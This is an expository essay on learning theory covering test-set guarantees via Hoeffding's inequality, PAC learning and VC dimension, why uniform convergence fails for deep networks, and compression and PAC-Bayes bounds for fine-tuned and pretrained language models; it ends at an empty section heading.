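# What it would take to prove the properties of AI systems that practitioners assume

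## What is taken for granted about a trained model, and what would count as proof?

A learned system, or model, is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as "cat" or "no cat". Its parameters are adjustable numbers that an algorithm has set from data. In a neural network, now the usual kind of model, the parameters are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes the output to the next layer. Without the non-linear functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear map. Large networks have billions of parameters, and many networks have more parameters than training examples.

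A developer trains a model using a training set, a collection of examples with the right answers attached, and a loss function, which scores how bad an output is compared with the right answer. The parameters start at random values. Gradient descent, the standard method, then changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training set. To find that direction, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The right loss depends on the user. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner.

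Most theory of classification uses a simpler score, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The training error is the average score on the training examples, which equals the share of them the model gets wrong. The true error is the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can observe the true error directly, so developers estimate it with the share of mistakes on a test set, a set of examples kept out of training. This framework assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, past or future, comes independently from one fixed probability distribution, which can be unknown.

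Training error and true error can differ greatly. Seldin imagines a university with 2n students and a program that has to predict from a student's number whether that student was born on an even or an odd date. The program is given the answers for n students drawn at random and stores them in a table, so it makes no training errors. But the table covers at most half of the students, and the program can only guess for the rest, so its expected true error is at least one quarter.

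### The assumptions

People who build and use models rely on a number of properties, mostly without stating them:

- The model does well on new data. A phone whose software learned from thousands of cat photographs recognises a cat that was in none of them.
- More data helps. A hospital that doubles its archive of labelled X-rays expects the next model to miss fewer fractures.
- Deployment resembles training. A firm fits a model to newspaper prose and applies it to short posts on social media.
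- Training settles down. An engineer starts a run in the evening and expects the loss to have levelled off by morning.
- Backpropagation returns the gradient. A programmer calls one line of a software library and takes the numbers that come back for the true slopes.
- Small changes to the input leave the output alone, a property known as robustness. A scratch on a stop sign does not turn it into a speed limit.
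- The verified network is the one that runs. A carmaker proves a property of a network on a workstation and ships the network on a chip.
- Answers agree with one another. A chatbot that puts the chance of rain at 70% puts the chance of a dry day at 30%.

Each of these assumptions has known exceptions, so a proof has to state conditions that rule the exceptions out. Stricter conditions make the proof apply to fewer models.

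### Axioms, proofs and two kinds of consistency

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept as a starting point without proof. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nearly all of mathematics can rest on one standard list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC. A statement is independent of a list of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The classic example is Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which is independent of his other axioms because some geometries satisfy all of his axioms and others satisfy all but this one.

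A family of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finite time. For example, it is decidable whether a whole number is prime, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable whether a computer program will ever stop. Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions. It is easy to confuse with independence, which is a relation between a single statement and some axioms.

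A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, whether or not it can find one fast. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false in a way that makes the formula true. Trying every setting of n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. No one has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, or proved that none exists.

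Much of what people call the theory of deep learning is not proof in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes between theorems with fully stated hypotheses, proof sketches that may leave out technical conditions, and empirical laws. The scaling laws that describe how loss falls as models and data grow are empirical laws. They are curves fitted to measurements, and they can be excellent guides even if no one knows why they hold.

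Statisticians and logicians use the word "consistency" for different things. A learning method is statistically consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow without limit. (The lowest possible error need not be zero, since two patients with identical symptoms may have different diseases.) A system is logically consistent if its answers can all be true together, or if its stated probabilities obey the laws of probability. Axioms are consistent in this logical sense if no contradiction follows from them. Neither kind of consistency guarantees the other. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is logically consistent but learns nothing from the weather, and a method can approach the lowest possible error while still contradicting itself at every stage.

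### Five kinds of strength

A guarantee about a model can be demanding in ways that have little to do with one another.

Proofs can differ in the strength of the axioms they use. The ZFC axioms are more than enough to prove most theorems about learning, and many theorems need much weaker ones. But ZFC can't settle some questions about learnability. Reverse mathematics studies which axioms a given theorem requires.

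Assumptions about the data usually matter more in practice. Seldin distinguishes two ways the i.i.d. assumption can fail. The training examples may depend on one another, in which case the observed error may approach the true error slowly or not at all. Or the new data may come from a different distribution than the training data, as when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is used on Twitter posts. Sometimes the model causes the change. For example, if a program predicts congestion on a network link and operators reroute traffic in response, the prediction becomes wrong.

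Some guarantees, and many impossibility results, depend on unproved hypotheses about computation. They usually take the form "if problem A is hard, then no fast algorithm does B". The implication is a theorem, but it doesn't establish the conclusion unless the hypothesis is true, and two well-established hypotheses were refuted in October 2026. Computer scientists had long supposed that it takes about n² steps to determine whether three of n given numbers add up to zero (the 3SUM problem), and about n³ steps to find the shortest paths between all pairs of n points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave algorithms that need on the order of n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm and checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. By November, *3SUM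 Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had given a different, simpler fast algorithm for 3SUM on whole numbers.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the improved exponent saves less than 2%, before counting the overhead of a more complicated method. The result matters more to anyone who relies on such hypotheses, because the evidence for them had been decades of failed attempts to do better. But it has no bearing on NP-completeness, since both problems already had fast algorithms, and it doesn't affect the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm for satisfiability does substantially better than 2ⁿ.

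The logical language needed to state a property also affects how hard the property is to prove. "No picture within this distance of that one gets a different label" can be written as a formula about real numbers. "The model recognises cats" cannot, because nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels, and the theory can represent cats only through labelled examples. Richer languages can express more properties, but those properties are harder to check. An algorithm exists that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the words "for all" and "there is", but no algorithm decides every such statement about whole numbers.

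Finally, a proof depends on its model of arithmetic. Mathematicians reason about exact real numbers, but computers round them to floating-point numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that most verification programs treat a network as if it computed exactly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct bound on the exact output need not hold for the rounded one. Impossibility results also depend on which operations are allowed. A program that can only add numbers and take minima provably needs about n³ steps to find all shortest paths, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams get below n³ because their method also multiplies integers.

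### A guarantee from 10,000 test examples

One useful guarantee requires very little on most of these counts. Suppose a team finishes a model and will not change it. The team then collects 10,000 fresh labelled examples, and the model gets 800 of them wrong, a test error of 8%. The guarantee is about how far the true error can be from 8%.

Write L for the true error, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the model gets example i wrong and 0 if it does not. The team settled on the model before the examples arrived, and the examples come independently from the same distribution as future ones. So the Zᵢ are independent, each equals 1 with probability L, and the test error is their average. The task is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from 10,000 tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 applies to any n independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1 and have mean L:

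P( |average − L| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof uses the quantity e^(λ(S − nL)), where S is the sum of the Zᵢ, nL is its expected value and λ is any positive number. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so it is enough to bound the mean of this exponential. Because the Zᵢ are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one for each example. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the average exceeds L by ε or more is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for deviations downwards, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

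Now set the right-hand side equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) = √( 3.689 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136

With 95% confidence, the true error lies within 1.36 percentage points of the test error, here between about 6.6% and 9.4%. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin only to 1.95 points, but halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set, since the true error L is a fixed number. If many teams each drew their own 10,000 examples to test this model, we would expect at most one in twenty to get a test error more than 1.36 points from L.

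The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or how many parameters it has. The argument uses only finite sums and elementary facts about the exponential function, so weak axioms are enough, and it involves no hypothesis about computation. The result also holds despite rounding, because the team counts the mistakes of the program as it actually runs, but the team must then deploy that same program. When errors are rare, the margin is wider than it needs to be. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) considers how many questions it takes to establish that a system gives ridiculous answers with probability below 0.00052. Fewer than 10,000 are enough with the Chernoff bound, a sharper inequality, while Hoeffding's inequality requires more than five million even if none of the answers is ridiculous.

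The conditions all concern the data, and they are easy to break. Test questions are not independent when they come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty in a test score, can be more than three times larger when calculated to account for such groups. If the standard error triples, 10,000 questions give only as much precision as about 1,100 independent ones. The usual confidence intervals can also be unreliable for small tests, because they rest on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of questions, but with 100 its margin of error is 13.6 percentage points.

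Tuning on the test set is the subtler failure. Suppose the team tests one model, dislikes the result, then trains another and keeps it because it does better on the same test set. The test set has now helped to choose the model, so the score probably overstates how good the model is. Seldin stresses that data does not become a test set just by being called one. If the team lists its candidates in advance, it can correct for the selection by widening the margin a little, from 1.36 to 2.3 points for 1,000 candidates. If each new candidate depends on earlier scores, this correction no longer applies and the safe course is to collect fresh data. The problem is worse with public datasets, because many research groups try their methods on the same examples, publish the best results and keep no common count of the attempts. Seldin regards many popular datasets as heavily overfitted, meaning that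 the published scores depend heavily on the particular examples.

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the true error, which is an average, so a model with an error of 8% could fail on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover data from another source or inputs that someone has altered on purpose. It also doesn't explain why the model does well. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, explaining a model's success on unseen data by its success on held-out data leaves open how training, which had no access to the held-out data, produced such a model.

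An explanation would have to start from the training set, where Hoeffding's inequality can't simply be applied to the training error as it is to the test error. For any model fixed in advance, samples that make its observed error badly misleading are rare. But these samples differ from model to model, and training selects the model based on the sample. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that every training set is misleading about the model it produces. This happens with the table of birthdays, which has zero training error whichever students are in the sample and is still useless for everyone else.

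## Why should a model that fits its training data do well on new data?

The table of birthdays does badly because nothing limits the rules it can express, so some table fits any set of dates. Learning theorists therefore begin by limiting the learning algorithm to a set of rules called a hypothesis class. This might be every straight line that separates two groups of points, or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network.

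The standard definition of learning such a class goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for every error margin ε and failure probability δ above zero, some fixed algorithm can take a finite number n of i.i.d. examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, return a rule whose true error is within ε of the best in the class. The number n can depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution of the data. Since the comparison is with the best rule in the class, a class of poor rules can be easy to learn.

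Suppose a clinic calls a patient's results normal exactly when blood pressure and blood sugar each lie within a certain range. On a chart with the two measurements as axes, the normal patients are those inside a rectangle R. A program is given n labelled patients but not the ranges, and it returns the smallest rectangle containing all the normal ones. This rectangle lies inside R, so it misclassifies only normal patients who fall between the two rectangles.

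Now mark four strips inside R, one along each side, each just wide enough to contain a random patient with probability ε/4. (If R as a whole has probability below ε, any answer inside it is good enough.) If every strip contains at least one of the n patients, the program's rectangle reaches into all four strips, and its true error is at most ε. All n patients miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/4). The chance that they miss at least one of the four is therefore at most 4e^(−nε/4), and this is no more than δ when

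n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

For ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 80 × ln 80 ≈ 350.6, so 351 patients are enough for any distribution of blood pressure and blood sugar.

### A guarantee for every rule at once

The general method is to prove uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. Because this holds for every rule at once, it holds for the rule the algorithm chooses after seeing the data. Suppose the algorithm picks the rule with the lowest training error. That rule's true error is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most the best rule's true error plus ε. The chosen rule's true error is therefore within 2ε of the best rule's.

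For a class of N rules, uniform convergence follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. On n training examples, each rule's training error differs from its true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), so the chance that this happens for any of the rules is at most 2Ne^(−2nε²). A team that lists its candidate rules in advance can use this bound to correct for choosing among them. With 10,000 examples, going from 1,000 candidates to a million widens the margin of error only from 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of N.

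Most classes are infinite, so Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted the different ways a class can label a given set of m points, since many rules give the same labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For axis-aligned rectangles it is 4. Four points arranged in a diamond can receive all 16 labellings, but among any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest cannot exclude the rest. The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. The rules "yes if sin(ωx) is positive" have a single parameter, ω, and infinite VC dimension.

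A result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma turns the VC dimension d into a count. On m points, a class has at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d

labellings, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m, and the inequality holds for m ≥ d. With d = 4 and 100 points there are at most about 4.1 million labellings, out of roughly 10³⁰ conceivable ones. The lemma follows from a neat fact: any collection of labellings can label at least as many different subsets in every possible way as it has members. To prove this, set one point aside. The collection then splits into the distinct labellings of the other points, plus a second copy of those that occurred with both labels on the point set aside. By induction the fact holds for each part. Every subset that the second part labels in all ways can also take in the extra point, so the two counts add up without overlap. If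 no subset larger than d qualifies, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets of size d or less.

The lemma counts labellings on a finite set of points, but the true error depends on all possible inputs. The standard proof connects the two using a second, imaginary sample.

1. Imagine a "ghost" sample of n further examples from the same distribution. If some rule's training error is off by ε, then with probability at least one half its error on the ghost sample is near its true error (this needs nε² ≥ 2). The two samples then disagree by at least ε/2. So the chance of a misleading rule is at most twice the chance of such a disagreement.
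2. The disagreement depends only on how rules label the 2n points of the two samples. By the lemma, there are at most (2en/d)^d labellings to consider.
3. Pair each real example with a ghost example and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Swapping changes no probabilities, since all the examples come from the same source. For a fixed labelling, the disagreement becomes an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and by Hoeffding's inequality it reaches ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/8).
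4. The union bound over all the labellings gives a total failure probability of at most 4(2en/d)^d e^(−nε²/8).

The exponential outweighs the power of n once n is large enough, so any finite VC dimension is enough. But for rectangles with ε = δ = 0.05, this general formula requires about 172,000 examples, compared with 351 for the direct argument. Part of the difference arises because the direct argument assumes that some rectangle is perfect, and the general proof doesn't. Sharper proofs require only a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

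A class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned. For any n, it can label some set of 2n points in every possible way, as in the university example with 2n students. If the labels are random, any learner that has seen half of them has an expected error of at least one quarter. These facts make up the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. For yes-or-no classification, and under a regularity condition that textbooks often omit, four properties of a class are equivalent: it has finite VC dimension, it has uniform convergence, it is PAC learnable, and choosing the rule with the lowest training error learns it.

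### Why this fails to explain deep networks

A neural network with a fixed design has a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to it, but that dimension can be very large. Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2019 that for common networks it is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. When the VC dimension exceeds the number of training examples, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

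Training might still have reached only a small, simple part of the class. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. Standard networks, trained in the standard way, still reached zero training error, but they got about 90% of test images wrong, the same as random guessing. With the true labels, one of the same networks got about 86% of test images right, even without the usual measures against overfitting. A bound computed only from the network's design, the training method and the number of examples is the same in both cases. To be valid for the random labels, it has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, so it can't explain the success with the true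 labels.

Theorists then looked for bounds that adapt to the data and the training method. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that uniform convergence might fail even when the class of models is as small as possible, containing only those the algorithm produces on typical samples from the data distribution. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs combine a weak signal, which determines the label, with many coordinates of pure noise. After training, the weights contain both the signal and some of the noise from the training examples. The learned noise has little effect on new inputs, because in high dimensions new noise is almost perpendicular to old noise, so the true error is close to zero.

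Reversing the noise in each training example, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a sample exactly as probable as the original. The classifier gets every example in this reversed sample wrong, because the imprint now points against the signal and outweighs it. So for nearly every sample, even this minimal class contains a model that is almost perfect on new data and wrong on every example in the sample. The smallest margin that uniform convergence can guarantee is therefore close to 100 points, although the algorithm generalises very well. Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a small neural network on artificial data. Their theorem covers only one kind of classifier, one family of distributions, and bounds that rest on uniform convergence.

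### No bound is tight for everything

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) give a more general limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. The title is a reply to a 2020 study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who measured more than a dozen proposed bounds and found that none was tight in every case. Gastpar and colleagues asked whether a better bound could exist. They considered every formula that estimates the true error from the training set and the learned model. They called a class of rules estimable if some such formula is accurate with high probability for every algorithm and every distribution that some rule in the class fits perfectly.

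In the university example, an error estimate based only on the table and the training data can't be accurate for every program. Suppose one program ignores the data and always returns a table its programmer typed in, which happens to be right for all 2n students. A second program copies the n training answers and fills in the rest by tossing coins. Both tables fit the training data perfectly, and nobody can tell from the table or the data how the other n answers were produced. The true error is 0 in the first case and about 1/4 in the second, so any single estimate is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. An upper bound that is valid in both cases has to be at least about 1/4, which makes it loose for the perfect table.

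By the theorem, for a class of VC dimension d and a training set of n ≤ d/2 examples, no estimate computed from the training set and the learned model is reliably within (d − n)/(4d) of the true error, up to a term that vanishes as d grows. With n = d/2, that bound is 1/8. A formula that is accurate for the simple programs with the right table built in must be inaccurate for roughly half of all pairings of a distribution with an algorithm that fits its training data, so the failure does not depend on one contrived distribution. In the paper, "overparameterised" means that no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from n examples, which is related to the number of parameters but not the same thing.

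Also knowing the algorithm helps only to a point. Gastpar and colleagues proved that the better an algorithm learns some favoured part of a rich class of rules, the less accurately anyone can estimate its error across the whole class. In their example, each rule multiplies the digits of an input by hidden coefficients and takes the sum modulo 11. Any two different rules agree on exactly 1/11 of inputs, so a learned rule is either always right or wrong on 10/11 of them. With too few examples, several rules fit the data, and an algorithm with a built-in preference returns the favoured one. That rule is right if the true rule lies in the favoured part of the class and badly wrong otherwise, but the sample often looks the same in both cases. No formula can therefore estimate the error to within 0.45 with probability above 0.6, while guessing at random between the two possible errors would succeed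 half the time. Neural networks can represent rules like these, and some specially designed networks can learn part of such a class, but it is unclear how closely photographs or text resemble sums modulo 11.

The theorems don't make any existing bound false, and a low bound for a particular model is still a guarantee about that model. A bound can also be tight for a chosen combination of algorithm and distribution, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new bound state which distributions they have in mind, or which classes the algorithm can't learn. The theorems don't affect estimates from a fresh test set, because it provides information that is in neither the training set nor the model. Researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover, as Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge.

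### Short descriptions

One family of bounds has given useful numbers for large networks. In these bounds, the penalty for each model grows with the length of that model's own description rather than with the size of the whole model class.

Before seeing the data, fix a code that assigns strings of bits to models, such that no model's string is the beginning of another's. A theorem of Leon Kraft then guarantees that the numbers 2^(−K), where K is the length of a model's string, add up to at most 1 over all models. So the permitted failure probability δ can be shared out unequally, with a share of δ × 2^(−K) for a model of K bits. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model with its own share, and then the union bound, gives the formula that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use in *Requential Coding*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

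true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Take n = 1,000,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A model that takes K = 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, has a penalty of

√( (69,315 + 3) / 2,000,000 ) ≈ 0.19

A billion parameters stored in 16 bits each make K = 16 billion, and with a million examples the penalty is about 74. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 0.5 would take about 22 billion examples. With only a million, a penalty of 0.05 requires a model that fits into about 900 bytes.

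This kind of bound does distinguish between true and random labels. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten categories, so a model that reproduces a typical random labelling needs a description of at least about 166,000 bits. With n = 50,000, the penalty is then above 1, as it should be for random labels. A network that has found real regularities in the images may have a much shorter description, and if someone can find that description, the bound is low.

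PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, generalises the idea from single models to probability distributions over models. The user fixes a "prior" distribution P before seeing the data, and training produces a "posterior" Q. The theorem bounds the average true error of a model drawn at random from Q, in a version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) state in *Bound to Disagree*:

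average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q, and measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If Q is concentrated on one model and P gives that model probability 2^(−K), the divergence is K ln 2, which is a description length of K bits expressed in nats. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes theory to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their bounds apply to networks whose weights are drawn at random around the trained values, not to one fixed network.

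### Paying only for the change

The code can be anything, as long as nobody uses the data to choose it. It can even contain a complete pretrained language model. If a developer fine-tunes that model, meaning that they train it further for a specific task, only the description of the change counts toward the bound. The pretrained model must not have learned from the examples used in the bound, and this is hard to verify for public datasets.

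*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to safety judges, which are language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. The usual lightweight way to fine-tune, LoRA, adds small trainable tables of numbers alongside the frozen weights. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 300,567 examples, those tables took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe, and every bound for LoRA was vacuous. The alternative, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer and rounds it to 2 bits. For a judge with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the whole change can fit into 80 bits, with 64 for the numbers and 16 for a common scale.

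With LoRA-GT, the guaranteed error on BeaverTails was between 16.9% and 22.6% across five judges with up to 8 billion parameters. For changes this small, the formula above gives a penalty of about one to three percentage points, so most of the guaranteed error comes from the judge's mistakes on its training examples. The guarantee covers the rounded judge, which can be deployed as it is. It holds only while the model the judge supervises, that model's settings and the mix of prompts stay the same.

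The rounded judge was also 2.1 to 6.7 points less accurate on test data than the one tuned with ordinary LoRA. With 300,000 examples, a team could instead set aside 10,000, train the better judge on the rest and get a margin of 1.36 points from the test set. Even on the smallest dataset, with 792 examples, holding back half gives a margin of about 6 points, while the formula's margin for 80 bits is 19 points. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula. They favour the training-set bound because labelled safety data are scarce and the bound allows all of them to be used for training. They also argue that a test score doesn't show which properties of a model help it to generalise.

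A prompt is an even shorter description. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for an instruction that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using only 150 to 300 labelled comments. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction after reading a sentence about the task. "Is this hate speech?" is so predictable in that context that it takes only about 25 bits to encode. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, barely better than tossing a coin, while its measured test error was 11.2%. An elaborate instruction, chosen for accuracy alone, took about 120 bits and had a vacuous bound. Its test error was slightly higher, at 14.1%, although the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. The guarantee applies to the exact prompt that a user would deploy.

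Limiting what training can learn from the data also limits the description. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made random changes to some of a model's weights, compared the versions on the full training set and kept only the outcome of each comparison. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b different final models, however many weights change, so b can be used in place of K. On the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 150 comparisons give a margin of about 8.5 points at 95% confidence.

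This guarantee covers the final model itself, at full precision, but its margin was larger than the improvements from tuning. Averaged over five runs of 150 comparisons, Llama 3.1-8B went from 55.0% to 55.2% on the test problems, and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct from 80.0% to 82.9%. The bound therefore rules out severe overfitting but doesn't establish that the tuning helped.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a stronger result. In this kind of training, a model generates answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The answers are random and their distribution depends on the model, which makes a proof harder. The paper deals with this by drawing all the random numbers in advance, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. Each answer is then a fixed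 function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, so the compression argument still works, with a small extra term for the finite number of answers per problem.

To keep the description short, they first trained a teacher model with ordinary LoRA, then trained a student to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers. The student started from the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B, but had very few trainable numbers, which they then rounded to five levels. The changes to the student compressed to about 1/14,800 of the size of the teacher's. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems each, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's own. Beating the base model is a harder test than beating a guess, because it shows that training taught the model something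 that carries over to new problems of the same kind. But the guarantee covers only the student, which reached 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

### Covering the model that nobody compressed

A developer may not want to deploy a compressed student. Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a simple surrogate to the original model by measuring how often the two disagree. When the original is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two give different answers, so the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the probability of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, and unlabeled inputs are usually easy to get.

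They tried this on a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a larger one for CIFAR-10. The table gives the measured error of each original model and the upper bounds on it from three kinds of surrogate.

| Original model | Measured test error | Bound, compressed surrogate | Bound, PAC-Bayes surrogate | Bound, surrogate trained on a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.50% | 3.45% | 4.83% | 1.79% |
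| CIFAR-10 network | 5.84% | 35.06% | 28.13% | 17.36% |

An older type of bound, based on the size of the network's weights, came to about 3 × 10⁸ percent for the MNIST network and 4 × 10²¹ percent for the CIFAR-10 network. The best results come from the surrogate trained on a random subset, which the researchers tested on the rest of the training data, so this is in effect a held-out test. The compressed surrogates also began as networks pretrained on part of the training data, 20% for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the compressed stage of training that followed improved the surrogate little, if at all, so that bound too gets most of its strength from data that the pretrained network had not seen.

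The method works less evenly for language models. On Amazon product reviews, with a loss that can't exceed 0.18, the bound for DistilBERT was 0.059 and the measured value was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the measured value was 0.010.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also aimed to certify unmodified language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Their bound depends on how many features are in use, plus terms for the information lost in the rewriting. The loss is the number of bits per token (a word or piece of a word), after mixing some uniform guessing into the model's predictions so that the loss stays finite. For GPT-2 Small the bound was 14.84 bits, where guessing scores 15.62 and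 the measured loss was 7.37. For Gemma-2B it was 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing and a measured 6.43. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but they are about twice the measured loss. (The measured losses are for the model with the rewritten layer in place, which differs from the original by half a bit or less.)

The evidence that sparse features explain generalisation is weak here. The data were held out and the language model was frozen beforehand, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and would add less than 0.1 bit to the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that this bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation in terms of the model's internal structure. However, 24,399 of the 24,576 features in GPT-2's dictionary were in use, so the vocabulary was not small. Their bound's penalty of about 7 bits comes mostly from a loose estimate of the number of ways to choose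 those features. Choosing the used features is equivalent to choosing the 177 unused ones, and counting the choices that way reduces the penalty to about 1.4 bits, so the size of the bound depends more on the counting than on anything the network learned.

### Describing a whole language model

The bounds for fine-tuned models take the pretrained model as given, so they don't explain why it is good. For a bound on pretraining, the description has to include everything the model learned from its text. Until recently the best method was to round each weight to 4 bits, so the description grew in proportion to the number of weights.

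Qiu and colleagues describe the training instead. A student and a teacher with the same design train side by side, the teacher on real text. At each step the student generates candidate texts, using random numbers from a known seed, and a selection procedure picks one so that the picks follow the teacher's distribution. The student then trains on the pick. Anyone who has the seed and the list of picks can repeat the student's training exactly, so the list completely describes the student. Recording a pick takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two nearly agree. Producing the list would take impractically long, but the bound requires only its length, which they can estimate by simulating the process.

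For models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the description took about one bit per parameter. The corresponding bound for language models has a penalty of C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, where C is the description length in bits per training token multiplied by ln 2, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. This leaves out a small term for the confidence level. With 50,257 possible tokens, the penalty at one bit per parameter is 0.64 nats plus the term for variation. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and guessing at random gives a loss of 10.8 nats. At four bits per parameter, the penalty is 2.03 nats plus a larger term for variation. The guarantee applies to the student, which imitates the teacher with a slightly higher loss, and not to the teacher.

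Larger models needed shorter descriptions than smaller ones to reach a given loss, despite having up to a hundred times as many parameters. With the amount of training text fixed at two billion tokens, larger models had better bounds and lower measured loss on new text. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its description grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass. Parameter counts don't predict any of these results. On this account, a large network can generalise well because training leaves it with a function much simpler than its size allows. No theorem yet shows why gradient descent should find such functions.

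## What do the standard proofs leave unstated, and how strong are the axioms they use?

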